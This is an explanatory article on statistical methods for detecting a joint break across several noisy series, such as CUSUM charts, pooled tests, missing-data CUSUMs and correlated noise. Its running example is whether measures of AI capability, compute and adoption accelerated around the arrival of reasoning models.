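# Detecting a joint break across several AI progress series

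## The series, the breaks and the two effects of watching many at once

Joint break detection is the statistical problem of deciding whether several series of measurements changed course together. Engineers face it when many sensors monitor one machine, and economists when many indicators track one economy. It also arises when people ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing faster than it used to. Several organisations publish figures on what AI models can do, how much computation goes into them and how widely people use them. Most of these series are noisy and many are short, often with only a dozen or two useful points, so we can rarely tell from one series whether the pace changed.

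### What the series measure and how fast they move

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. It stops being informative once models score close to full marks, so the research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). A statistical model estimates one ECI score for each AI model from its benchmark results. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the current pace of the frontier, the best score to date, at 14 points a year. The frontier has moved at that pace since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Non-reasoning models advanced by 6 points a year.

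METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and measures difficulty by their completion times, or by expert estimates where it has no reliable timings. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve of the chance of success against human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

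METR (2026) recalled in January that horizons in the original data set doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, or grew a little over threefold a year. The pace was faster towards the end of that period. The longest horizon rose from 22 minutes for OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to 289 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, according to METR's figures as reproduced by Epoch AI. This thirteenfold rise in 14 months is equivalent to doubling about every four months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

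Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend through them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through METR's calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate, so the series is better evidence of how fast horizons are growing than of how long they are.

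Other series measure the inputs to AI. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by 2.5 times a year since 2024. That series grew about sixfold in 2023, so a break can be a slowdown as well as an acceleration.

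Adoption series come from surveys and usage records. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that near-daily AI use had more than doubled. Financial series track AI companies' revenue and spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts yearly growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. Spending figures are a poor substitute for revenue figures because a company can commit to computing capacity well before customers pay for what it produces.

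Compute, horizons and spending grow exponentially, so analysts take their logarithms to turn a constant growth rate into a straight line. The ECI frontier is already close to straight without this step, so the same methods can be applied to all four series.

### Breaks, baselines and residuals

A changepoint, or break, is a date after which a series follows a different rule. In a level break, the series jumps once and then continues at its old growth rate. In a slope break, the growth rate changes and stays changed.

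To find either, an analyst first fits a trend, called the baseline, to the period before any suspected break. Subtracting the baseline from an observation gives its residual. The invented series below has a baseline that rises by one point a month, and its residuals normally scatter around zero with a standard deviation of one point. After month 6, the series jumps by 1.5 points.

| Month | Reading | Baseline | Residual | Running total (CUSUM) |
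|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101.4 | 101 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 101.1 | 102 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 103.7 | 103 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 103.8 | 104 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 106.1 | 105 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 104.9 | 106 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 108.2 | 107 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 109.8 | 108 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 109.9 | 109 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 111.9 | 110 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 11 | 112.6 | 111 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 113.3 | 112 | 1.3 | 5.7 |

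No residual after the break reaches two standard deviations, and the residual in month 9 is less unusual than the one in month 5, before the break. The evidence for the break is that six residuals in a row are positive. If the slope had changed instead, say from 1 point a month to 1.5, the residuals would have averaged 0.5 in month 7, 1.0 in month 8 and 1.5 in month 9. A slope break is therefore hard to see at first but becomes obvious as the residuals grow.

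A real series can jump and change slope at the same time. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models in its data up to September 2026, and another to the record-setting non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-mini, the reasoning line is at 137.3 points and the non-reasoning line is at about 132.6. The break therefore combines a jump of nearly five points with a steeper slope.

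An earlier Epoch AI analysis of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 described much the same history using only a slope break. It fitted two straight segments that had to meet, and the best fit put the bend in April 2024, with the pace rising from about 8 points a year to 15. Because the segments had to meet, the fit could not include a jump. If one did occur in September, the fit could only compensate with an earlier bend or a steeper second segment, so the kind of break an analyst allows for can affect the estimated date.

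### Errors, delays and the one-series CUSUM

A test for a break can fail in two ways. It can give a false alarm, which is a signal when no break has occurred, or it can miss a real break. A "5% test" gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a break of a given size.

Those two numbers suit a single test of a finished record. Someone who checks a series at every new reading needs measures of how the test performs over repeated checks. The average run length is the mean number of observations before a monitoring chart signals, and it should be long when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time from a real break to the alarm, and it should be short. There is a trade-off between the two, because a chart that reacts quickly to a real shift also reacts to an unlucky run of noise.

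The standard chart for detecting small, lasting shifts is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial inspection. To watch for an upward break, an analyst does the following at each reading:

1. Subtract the baseline and divide by the standard deviation of the noise. The result, z, is the residual in standard units.
2. Subtract an allowance k, usually half the smallest shift worth detecting. This keeps ordinary noise from piling up.
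3. Add the result to the running total S, which starts at zero. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Signal a break when S passes a threshold h.

In symbols, S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k).

The last column of the table uses k = 0.5 and a threshold of h = 4. Before the break, the total keeps returning to zero. From month 7 it climbs, because each residual exceeds the allowance, and it passes 4 in month 11, a detection delay of five months. The total was last zero in month 6, which gives a rough estimate of when the series changed. That estimate is exactly right here, but with other noise it could easily have been off by a month or two.

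With these settings, and with independent, normally distributed noise, the average run length is about 336 readings when nothing has changed. Raising h to 5 increases it to about 930, but also increases the delay in detecting a shift of 1.5 standard deviations from just under five readings to just under six. This trade-off works well for a factory that measures a part every minute, but is less attractive where readings are scarce.

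The ECI has few data points. Epoch AI's reasoning frontier has 13 record-setting models between September 2024 and June 2026, or one about every 53 days, and they scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If the pace rose by half, from 14 points a year to 21, the next four records would lie on average about one, two, three and four points above the old line. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 would typically pass its threshold at the fourth record, some seven months after the break. Even this estimate assumes that the baseline is known exactly, whereas a line fitted to 13 points may have the wrong slope, and the effect of that error on the residuals grows with each new record.

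### What changes with many series

If detecting a large acceleration takes seven months with one series, the obvious remedy is to watch more series. Doing so has two opposing effects.

Separate tests multiply false alarms. Suppose an analyst runs a 5% test on each of ten independent series and nothing has changed in any of them. Each test stays quiet with probability 0.95, so all ten stay quiet with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60. The chance of at least one false alarm is

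1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With twenty series it is 64%. Monitoring charts have the same problem. If ten independent CUSUMs each have an average run length of 336 readings, the first false alarm among them comes after about 34 readings on average. At one reading a month, that is less than three years, compared with 28 years for a single chart.

The arithmetic also applies to a commentator who looks through ten charts of AI progress and writes about the one that bends, even if they never thought of it as running ten tests. A reader who sees only that chart cannot tell how surprising the bend is without knowing how many others the commentator looked at.

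The simplest fix is to make each test stricter. Running ten tests at 0.5% each brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%, but each test then has less power to detect a real break. For example, if a series' average residual since the suspected break is expected to lie two standard errors above the baseline (a standard error is the typical noise in that average), a one-sided 5% test would detect the shift 64% of the time, and a 0.5% test only 28%.

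A pooled test combines the series before testing for a break, so it can add up evidence too weak to notice in any single series. Suppose each of ten series sits one standard error above its baseline. Noise alone would put a single series at least that high about 16% of the time, which is too often to suggest a break. But measured in standard errors, the ten deviations sum to 10, and if the series are independent, the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of only √10, or about 3.2. The sum is therefore about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, which noise alone would produce less than once in a thousand tries.

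Simple addition works well only when most of the series move. The figures below compare the two approaches when the noise is independent and each approach has an overall false-alarm rate of about 5%.

| What really happened | Power of ten separate tests at 0.5% each | Power of one test on the sum at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All ten series rose by one standard error | 45% | 94% |
| One series rose by three standard errors, nine did not move | 68% | 24% |

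The first row shows a dense break, one that affects most or all of the series. Pooling the series raises the chance of detecting it from about half to near certainty. The second row shows a sparse break, which affects only a few series. Here the noise from nine unaffected series obscures the one strong signal in the sum, and separate tests do far better. An analyst seldom knows beforehand which case applies. A new training method might raise only coding and mathematics scores. The noise in AI progress series is also not independent, because many of them include the same models, and this correlation changes the figures considerably.

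### The questions that pooling can answer

The first question is whether any of the series changed. A pooled test can answer this with a controlled rate of false alarms, before anyone can tell which ones did.

The next question is which series changed. In its April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found a clear acceleration in several of them around the time reasoning models arrived. It also warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way, and it wanted more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. A joint test on programming and mathematics scores could find very strong evidence of a break without showing whether AI had accelerated in general.

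The last is when the change happened. Epoch AI dated the bend in the ECI to April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, and found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Dates six months apart could come from two events, or from one event and noise in the estimates. If there was only one event, estimating a common date from both series together should narrow the seventeen-month interval.

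## Preparing series with irregular release dates and missing scores

The ECI is measured in points, time horizons in minutes and most benchmarks in per cent. New values appear whenever a company releases a model, and nobody runs every model on every test. To test these series together, an analyst first has to put them into a common form. This involves transforming each series so that steady progress is a straight line, choosing which models to include and how to measure time, fitting a baseline to the early part of the series, and dividing the residuals by their typical size. The analyst then has to decide how to handle gaps in the data.

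### Making steady progress a straight line

Logarithms already do this for compute, horizons and spending. In natural logs, a horizon that doubles every seven months has a slope of 1.19 per year, and one that doubles every four months has a slope of 2.08.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change these slopes, but an error that grows with task length does. If METR's harder tasks happened to go to stronger people, the slope could be wrong, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether this happened.

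Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so they need a different transformation. The usual one is the logit,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of correct answers. Suppose that models gain half a logit unit every quarter. Their scores run 12%, 18%, 27%, 38%, 50%, 62%, 73%, 82%, 88%. The quarterly gains rise from 6 points to 12 and then fall back to 6, so a chart of raw scores would show an acceleration followed by a slowdown, although the pace never changed.

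The logit also matches the statistical model behind the ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assume in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply the score rises with capability, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The logit of that score is α(C − D), which is linear in capability.

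Raw scores need correcting first, because random guessing earns about 25% on a four-option test and faulty questions can make a perfect score impossible. For one coding benchmark, Epoch AI subtracts the guessing rate from each score, divides by the difference between the highest achievable score and the guessing rate, and sets negative results to zero. The analyst must then move scores of exactly 0% or 100% slightly inwards, because their logits are infinite.

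Noise also grows near the ends of the scale. On a test of 100 questions, the sampling error is about 0.20 logit units at a score of 50% and 0.46 at 95%. A rise from 95% to 97% is 0.53 units, only slightly more than the sampling error at 95%.

How straight a trend line looks depends partly on convention. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the choice of a logistic curve sets the size of the intervals on the ECI, and that other curves fit benchmark data just as well. Lewis thinks this matters little for the broad shape of the ECI but a great deal for time horizons. In untransformed minutes, the time horizon grew more from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 than in all the progress before.

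Any smooth, increasing transformation leaves a sudden jump at the same date, but it can create or remove a gradual bend. A slope break is therefore more convincing if it still appears under a second plausible transformation. The analyst should choose the main transformation before looking at the suspected period.

### Which models to record

Epoch AI records progress in four ways:

- A frontier series keeps only the models that beat every earlier model when they came out.
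- A named-release series keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- A daily maximum carries the best score so far forward to every day until a new record replaces it.
- A daily interpolation draws a straight line from each record to the next.

The invented series below shows the effect of carrying scores forward. True capability rises by one point a month throughout. Companies set records in months 0, 6 and 12, and every two months after that.

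| Month | New record | True level | Carried forward | Shortfall | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | yes | 106 | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| 7 | | 107 | 106 | 1 | 107 |
| 8 | | 108 | 106 | 2 | 108 |
| 9 | | 109 | 106 | 3 | 109 |
| 10 | | 110 | 106 | 4 | 110 |
| 11 | | 111 | 106 | 5 | 111 |
| 12 | yes | 112 | 112 | 0 | 112 |
| 13 | | 113 | 112 | 1 | 113 |
| 14 | yes | 114 | 114 | 0 | 114 |
| 15 | | 115 | 114 | 1 | 115 |

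The carried-forward series is flat for six months and then jumps by six points. Averaging out the steps does not remove the effect of faster releases. The average shortfall drops from 2.5 points when records are six months apart to 0.5 points when they are two months apart. The series therefore moves up by two points relative to its old trend and stays there, as it would after a level break.

Interpolation removes this effect, but it can't fill in the days before a new record until that record is set, so it is no use for live monitoring. It also spreads out real jumps. If capability had jumped in month 11, the interpolated line would have steepened from month 6.

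Neither daily series adds any information. The 13 record-setting reasoning models in the ECI span about 640 days, so a test that treated each day as an independent observation would understate the standard error of an average by a factor of about seven.

A frontier series has no repeated values, but it is biased upward because each record is the best of several noisy scores. If two models are equally capable, the higher score is on average 0.56 standard deviations of noise above their true level. With five models, the highest is 1.16 above. If companies went from releasing two such models a quarter to releasing five, the measured frontier would rise even though no model was any better. A series of named releases has less of this bias, but it depends on which models a company chooses to give a new version number.

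### Which clock to use

The analyst can place models by calendar date or by order of release. Lewis imagines a company with a far stronger model ready, which it could release in one step or after a hundred small upgrades leading up to it by the same date. A chart that ranks models from worst to best would rise by one place in the first case and by a hundred in the second. A chart of scores against release order would have the opposite error, making the small upgrades look like slow progress.

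Calendar time is better for the baseline because it avoids both errors. The CUSUM can still advance in release order, since no new data arrives between records. The analyst can calculate each record's residual from the calendar baseline and enter it once. The average run length is then in records, so its length in years depends on how often records arrive. At one record every 53 days, 336 records take 49 years, or half that if records arrive twice as often.

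Series that update on different dates also need common time steps, such as quarters. A quarter with no new record can stay empty.

### Fitting the baseline and scaling the residuals

If the baseline window runs past a break, the fitted line tilts towards the new data and hides part of the change. Ho and colleagues extended a line fitted up to September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year. They acknowledged picking that date because reasoning models arrived then. Choosing a window this way uses some of the evidence being tested.

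A short window also makes the extrapolated line less accurate. If a line is fitted to eight quarterly values, its error one quarter after the window ends is typically 0.78 times the noise in a single observation. Four quarters after the window ends, it is 1.21 times that noise. The residual at that point combines the line's error with the noise in the new observation, so its standard deviation is 1.57 times the noise, and the analyst should divide the residual by that larger figure. The line's error pushes all the later residuals of a series in the same direction, so averaging more of them does not remove it.

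The analyst can estimate the noise with the standard deviation of the residuals in the window. If one outlying release would dominate that estimate, the median absolute deviation is safer. This is the median distance of the residuals from their median, multiplied by 1.48 to match the standard deviation of normally distributed noise.

### Why scores are missing

Ho and colleagues collected scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 entries, but theirs had 1,324, or 19%, even after they left out every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

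The simplest way to handle missing scores is to keep only the models with no gaps, which statisticians call complete-case analysis. The share of models this discards rises quickly with the number of series. *High-dimensional principal component analysis with heterogeneous missingness* (Zhu, Wang and Samworth, 2019) gives the example of a table in which each entry has a 1% chance of being missing. About 95% of the rows are complete with five columns, but only about 5% are with 300. At the 19% coverage of the benchmark data, and with independent gaps, one model in about 3,600 would have scores on any given five benchmarks.

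Missing scores cluster in real data because developers report many of the same popular tests, so more models remain than this suggests. But even two series can have few models in common. When Ho and colleagues compared each of 38 benchmarks with METR's time horizons, 20 shared fewer than five models with them.

Why scores are missing matters as much as how many are missing. *Graph-Based Change-Point Detection for Partially Observed High-Dimensional Data* (Liu and Chen, 2026) gives the standard definitions. Data are "missing completely at random" if the pattern of gaps is unrelated to the values. They are "missing at random" if the pattern may depend on observed values but not on the missing ones. In the remaining case, the pattern depends on the missing values themselves.

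AI scores are missing for different reasons. An evaluator may skip a model because the budget is tight. Evaluators also drop a test once published scores approach the ceiling, so these gaps depend on scores that are available. When a company withholds a poor result, the gap depends on the missing score itself.

Hard benchmarks tend to be introduced late. A benchmark introduced in 2025 cannot show a break in 2024 because it has no earlier scores for comparison. Its first scores may also be so close to zero that they reveal little about differences between models.

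Where gaps fall in the data affects which breaks an analyst can find. *Detection and Mode-Identification of Multiple Change Points in Tensor Factor Models* (2026) reports a simulation with breaks a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the record. Deleting a block of series from the second half hardly affected detection of the first break but made the other two harder to find. Retired AI benchmarks lack later scores and new ones lack earlier scores, so few series may cover both sides of a break.

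### Why filling the gaps is risky

Filling gaps with estimates before running an ordinary test can make a break harder to detect. Liu and Chen simulated records of 200 observations and 50 series, with 30% of the values missing. When they filled the gaps with each series' overall average, one standard test's power to detect a level break fell from 84% to 57%. The average mixes values from before and after the break, so using it to fill gaps shrinks the difference between the two periods.

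Filling gaps from neighbouring observations did far more damage. When the data had no break, tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate gave false alarms at least 98% of the time. Even with 10% of the values missing, the rate was between 29% and 46%. The filled values resemble their neighbours, which creates runs of similar values that the tests wrongly classify as separate periods. Daily interpolation between model releases has the same risk.

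Liu and Chen shuffle the order of the observations many times and fill in the missing values again after each shuffle, so that the threshold reflects the resemblance that filling creates. Their test also treats the pattern of gaps as part of the data, so it can signal a break when only that pattern changes. This is a problem for AI series, because benchmarks are often introduced and dropped.

### A CUSUM that skips the gaps

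Follain, Wang and Samworth (2021), in *High-dimensional changepoint estimation with heterogeneous missingness*, use only the values that exist. Their CUSUM looks back over a finished record and compares the average before a candidate date with the average after it, whereas Page's chart keeps a running total. For one series and a candidate break after time t, let L be the number of observed values up to t, R the number after t, and N = L + R. The missing-data CUSUM is

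√(LR/N) × (average of observed values after t − average of observed values up to t).

If either side has no values, the result is zero. The multiplier puts every result on the same noise scale. When the residuals have unit variance, the difference between the two averages has variance 1/L + 1/R, or N/(LR), so multiplying the difference by √(LR/N) gives it a variance of one. The multiplier also reduces the influence of series whose values are unevenly split. It is 2.24 with ten values on each side, but only 0.98 with one value before and twenty after.

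The table applies the formula to invented residuals in standard units. Series A has two gaps. Series B is a benchmark that first appeared in quarter 4.

| Candidate break after quarter | Residual A | Residual B | CUSUM A | CUSUM B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | – | 0.44 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 2 | −0.5 | – | 1.39 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 3 | – | – | 1.39 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.71 | 1.39 | 2.19 |
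| 5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.21 | 0.70 | 1.35 |
| 6 | – | 0.9 | 1.21 | 0.92 | 1.51 |
| 7 | 1.0 | – | 1.20 | 0.92 | 1.51 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | | | |

For a break after quarter 4, series A has three values on each side. Their averages are (0.3 − 0.5 + 0.2)/3 = 0 and (1.4 + 1.0 + 1.8)/3 = 1.4. The multiplier is √(3 × 3/6) = 1.22, which gives 1.22 × 1.4 = 1.71.

Series B has one earlier value, −0.2, and three later ones that average 1.4. The difference is 1.6, larger than in series A, but the multiplier is only √(1 × 3/4) = 0.87, so the result is 1.39. With equal weights and independent noise, the combined value is (1.71 + 1.39)/√2 = 2.19, higher than either series reaches alone. This is the largest value among seven candidate dates, so it is weaker evidence than the same value at a date chosen in advance.

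With many series, equal weights would let in noise from those that did not move. The full method, MissInspect, estimates the weights from the data:

1. Calculate the missing-data CUSUM for every series and every candidate date.
2. Give each series a starting weight, and use the weights to estimate a time profile that the series share.
3. Update each weight according to how well its series matches the profile. Shrink all the weights by a penalty, setting the smallest to zero, and repeat until they settle.
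4. Add up the weighted CUSUMs at each date. The estimated break is where the total is furthest from zero, or the middle date if several tie.

Pooling can also narrow the date of the break. If one series has values in January and May and another has one in March, the March value can show whether the break came before or after March.

Follain and colleagues proved that the difficulty of finding a joint break depends on the sum of qθ² across the series, where θ is the size of a series' shift and q is the probability of observing that series at a given time. A shift of two standard deviations in a series observed a quarter of the time counts as much as a shift of one in a complete series. Gaps in a series that did not shift make the break almost no harder to find.

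In one simulation, MissInspect dated a change more accurately than a method that filled the gaps first. Three of 2,000 series changed during a record of 1,200 time points. With about half the values missing, MissInspect's estimate was off by 1.6 time points on average, and the other method's by 7.4. With about 90% missing, the average errors were 45 and 295 time points.

The proofs assume that values are missing completely at random, though each series may have its own rate of gaps. A late start does not invalidate the CUSUM itself if its timing is unrelated to the noise in the scores. Selective testing is a more serious problem. If developers stop running an old test on their strongest models but keep running it on small, cheap ones, the observed average could fall even though every new model is better than the one it replaced. Follain and colleagues recommend modelling the cause of the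 gaps in such cases.

The proofs also assume equal, independent noise and a single level break. Scaling the residuals corrects for unequal noise. A slope break will still raise the average after it, but the estimated date will tend to be late, because the step that best fits a gradual climb falls somewhere in the middle of it. MissInspect returns a date even when there was no break, so the analyst needs a separate test for whether one occurred.

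### Tracking the pattern that the series share

*Change-point detection for high-dimensional time series with missing data* (Xie, Huang and Willett, 2012) uses the tendency of series to move together. If 100 measurements mostly follow one or two underlying quantities, each new set of measurements should lie close to a line or a gently curved surface in the space of possible values. The paper's algorithm approximates this surface with flat pieces.

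When new data arrive, the algorithm compares only the observed entries with the matching entries of each piece. The distance to the nearest piece is essentially the residual for that date. The algorithm then moves that piece slightly towards the new data and gradually discounts the old. Slow changes therefore leave the residuals steady, while an abrupt change makes them jump. The algorithm tracks the residuals on a chart for a single series and signals a change when their recent average departs too far from normal.

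In one simulation with 100 series and an average run length of 1,000, the average detection delay was 3.7 observations with complete data. It rose to 4.0 with 20% of the values deleted at random and to 5.4 with 40% deleted. The theoretical guarantee also requires enough observed values at each date, and a shared pattern spread over many series, so that those values can still locate a point on the surface. A Kalman filter for a common factor also handles missing values, but its estimates become less certain while data are absent.

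This approach, called subspace tracking, detects a general acceleration poorly. If every series speeds up in its usual proportion to the others, the data move further along the same surface and the residuals barely change. It is better at detecting changes in those proportions, for example when coding scores start rising faster than the rest. It also needs a long record to learn the surface, and the simulated break came after about 200 observations. For a dozen quarterly values per series, the missing-data CUSUM is more practical.

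## How correlation between series changes the value of pooling

When ten series each sit one standard error above their baselines, the sum of their deviations is 3.2 standard deviations above zero only if their noise is independent. If the noise in every pair of series has a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the sum rises from 3.2 to 9.1 standard errors, and the same sum is only 1.1 standard deviations above zero. Noise alone would produce a sum at least that high about 13% of the time. An analyst who kept the 5% threshold for independent series would get a false alarm in 28% of tests.

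Correlation does not always make a break harder to find. If only one series shifts, the others can help to reveal it.

### Signal strength

Let δ be the vector of shifts, with one entry for each series. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, which has the variance of each series on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. A pooled test can weight the series by a vector w and add them up. The break moves this weighted sum by w′δ, and the noise in the sum has variance w′Σw. The squared ratio of shift to noise is therefore

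(w′δ)² / (w′Σw).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights w = Σ⁻¹δ maximize this ratio, and its maximum is the signal strength, δ′Σ⁻¹δ. For one series, the signal strength is the squared shift divided by the noise variance, and for independent series it is the sum of those ratios. With N dates after the break and noise that is independent from date to date, the signal strength is N times as large.

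An analyst rarely knows δ in advance. Hotelling's T², the standard general test for several series, uses the average residuals x̄ in its place:

T² = N x̄′Σ⁻¹x̄.

When nothing has changed and Σ is known, T² follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, where p is the number of series. A break shifts that distribution upwards by an amount that depends only on Nδ′Σ⁻¹δ. *On the Feasibility of Parsimonious Variable Selection for Hotelling's T²-test* (Perlman, 2019) covers the case where Σ is unknown, in which power also rises strictly with this quantity. For a given number of series and dates, T² is therefore equally likely to detect any two breaks with the same signal strength, even if one is a large shift in a single series and the other a small shift in all of them.

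### Four series with correlated noise

Take four series whose noise has unit variance and the same correlation ρ in every pair, and suppose that all four shift by one standard deviation. The noise in each series has a shared part with variance ρ and a separate part with variance 1 − ρ. Averaging p series reduces the variance of the separate part to (1 − ρ)/p but leaves the shared part as it was. The signal strength is therefore

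1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/p) = p / (1 + (p − 1)ρ).

Pooling four series gives 4 times the signal strength of one series if they are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but only about 1.18 times if the correlation between them is 0.8. Adding more series can't raise this multiple above 1/ρ, which is 1.25 at ρ = 0.8. At that limit, four dates from each series are worth the same as five dates from one series. Going from four series to forty at ρ = 0.8 raises the multiple only from 1.18 to 1.24, while using four series with a correlation of 0.4 would raise it to 1.82.

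Forecasters face the same limit when they combine opinions. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to fewer independent ones, and that the upper bounds on their precision tend to be very low. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the limit of 1/ρ for equally correlated experts. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991) explains Clemen and Winkler's result using Mahalanobis distance, which is the square root of signal strength.

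If only one of the four series shifts, the signal strength at ρ = 0 is 1. At ρ = 0.8, the other three series provide a good estimate of the shared noise, and subtracting it leaves a noise variance of about 0.262 in the series that shifted. The signal strength is then 1/0.262, or about 3.82.

Bubeliny (2010), in *Hotelling's test for highly correlated data*, gives the formula for a shift of one standard deviation in m of p series:

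m(1 + (p − m − 1)ρ) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + (p − 1)ρ)).

At ρ = 0.8 and p = 4, this gives a signal strength of 3.82 when one series shifts, 5.29 when two do, 4.41 when three do and 1.18 when all four do. Whenever ρ is above 0.5, a shift in one series has a higher signal strength than an equal shift in all of them. When every series shifts equally, the formula reduces to p/(1 + (p − 1)ρ), which falls as ρ rises, so Bubeliny's claim that power always increases with correlation is wrong in that case.

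The table shows the power these values give for 5% tests with four dates after the break. The calculations treat the baseline and Σ as known, so real tests would have less power.

| What happened | ρ | Signal strength per date | Power of T² | Power of a one-sided test on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four series shifted | 0 | 4.00 | 91% | 99% |
| All four series shifted | 0.8 | 1.18 | 37% | 70% |
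| One series shifted | 0 | 1.00 | 32% | 26% |
| One series shifted | 0.8 | 3.82 | 90% | 14% |

When noise is positively correlated across series, a general test such as T² is best at finding a series that departs from the others, and gains least when they all move together, as they would in a general acceleration of AI. At ρ = 0.8, T² detects the shared shift 37% of the time, whereas a one-sided test on any one of the four series, chosen beforehand, detects it 64% of the time. T² has less power partly because it also looks for falls, and partly because it allows for every possible pattern of shifts across the four series. Applying the one-sided test to the sum of all four series raises the power only from 64% to 70%.

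Perlman found similar cases when Σ has to be estimated. With ten equally shifted series, twelve observations and a large enough shift, T² has more power on some pair of series than on all ten, whatever the positive correlation. The calculations cover only special cases, and Perlman calls the evidence "fragmentary and incomplete". Still, twelve observations is a realistic number for AI series.

*Scalable changepoint and anomaly detection in cross-correlated data* (Tveten, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2020) compared tests that model correlation with tests that ignore it. Every threshold was set to give about 5% false alarms on correlated data. In one example with ten series and a correlation of 0.5, one temporary shift affected two series, another affected all ten, and a third affected only one. The method that modelled correlation found all three shifts, while the other found only the shift in all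 ten series. But in simulations with 100 strongly correlated series that all shifted by the same amount, the test that ignored correlation was more powerful, even when the other test used the true covariance matrix. Tveten and colleagues explain that an equal shift in every series resembles the variation that a model with positive correlation already allows for.

### Where the correlation comes from

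Series can be correlated because they share a trend, they share noise or the same real event affected them all. Only the shared noise should weaken the evidence for a break.

Any two series that rise over time are correlated, even if their short-term movements have nothing in common. Zhu (2026, *One Capability or Many*) found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between twelve benchmarks scored on the same 96 model configurations. Release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor behind them. Subtracting a baseline from each series removes this shared trend. Putting 0.79 into Σ without subtracting the baselines would treat ordinary progress as noise.

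Correlation can remain after such an adjustment. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the effect of model size from scores on a set of benchmark subtasks, and the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. If the residuals of every pair of AI progress series had a correlation of 0.48, the limit 1/ρ would be about 2.1. However, both studies compare strong models with weak ones, so neither correlation is a direct estimate of the noise correlation between frontier series.

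Frontier series share noise because the same few models supply them all. If a company releases a record-setting model 30 days late, the model's ECI residual is about 1.2 points lower at the current pace of 14 points a year, and its time horizon is about 16% below trend if horizons double every four months. Neither residual reflects a change in the model's capability. If the analyst tests a benchmark and an index that includes it as separate series, the benchmark's errors appear in both. A change in measurement can also act as shared noise, but the estimate of Σ won't include it if no such change occurred during the baseline period.

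A new training method that improves every kind of task can cause a real change in all the series. If the change lasts, it belongs in δ, because the test is meant to detect it. The covariance matrix alone cannot separate this change from shared noise, since both move the series in the same direction. Their duration helps distinguish them, because a late release affects one set of residuals, while a real level break affects every set after it.

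### Estimating the noise covariance from few dates

The obvious estimate of Σ is the sample covariance of the baseline residuals, but it needs far more data than AI series usually provide. With ten series, the analyst has to estimate 10 variances and 45 correlations. If each series has eight quarterly baseline values and a fitted line, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse for seven or more series, so the analyst can't calculate T².

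Using fewer series avoids that problem, but the correlation estimates are still imprecise. With eight quarters of data, an estimated correlation of 0.5 between two series has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.9.

Overestimating a correlation can cause false alarms. Suppose two series have unit variance and a true correlation of 0.7, and their residuals at one date are 0.5 and −0.5. The correct T² is 1.7, well below the 5% threshold of 6.0. If the analyst estimates the correlation as 0.95, T² is 10, because such closely related series should almost never differ by that much.

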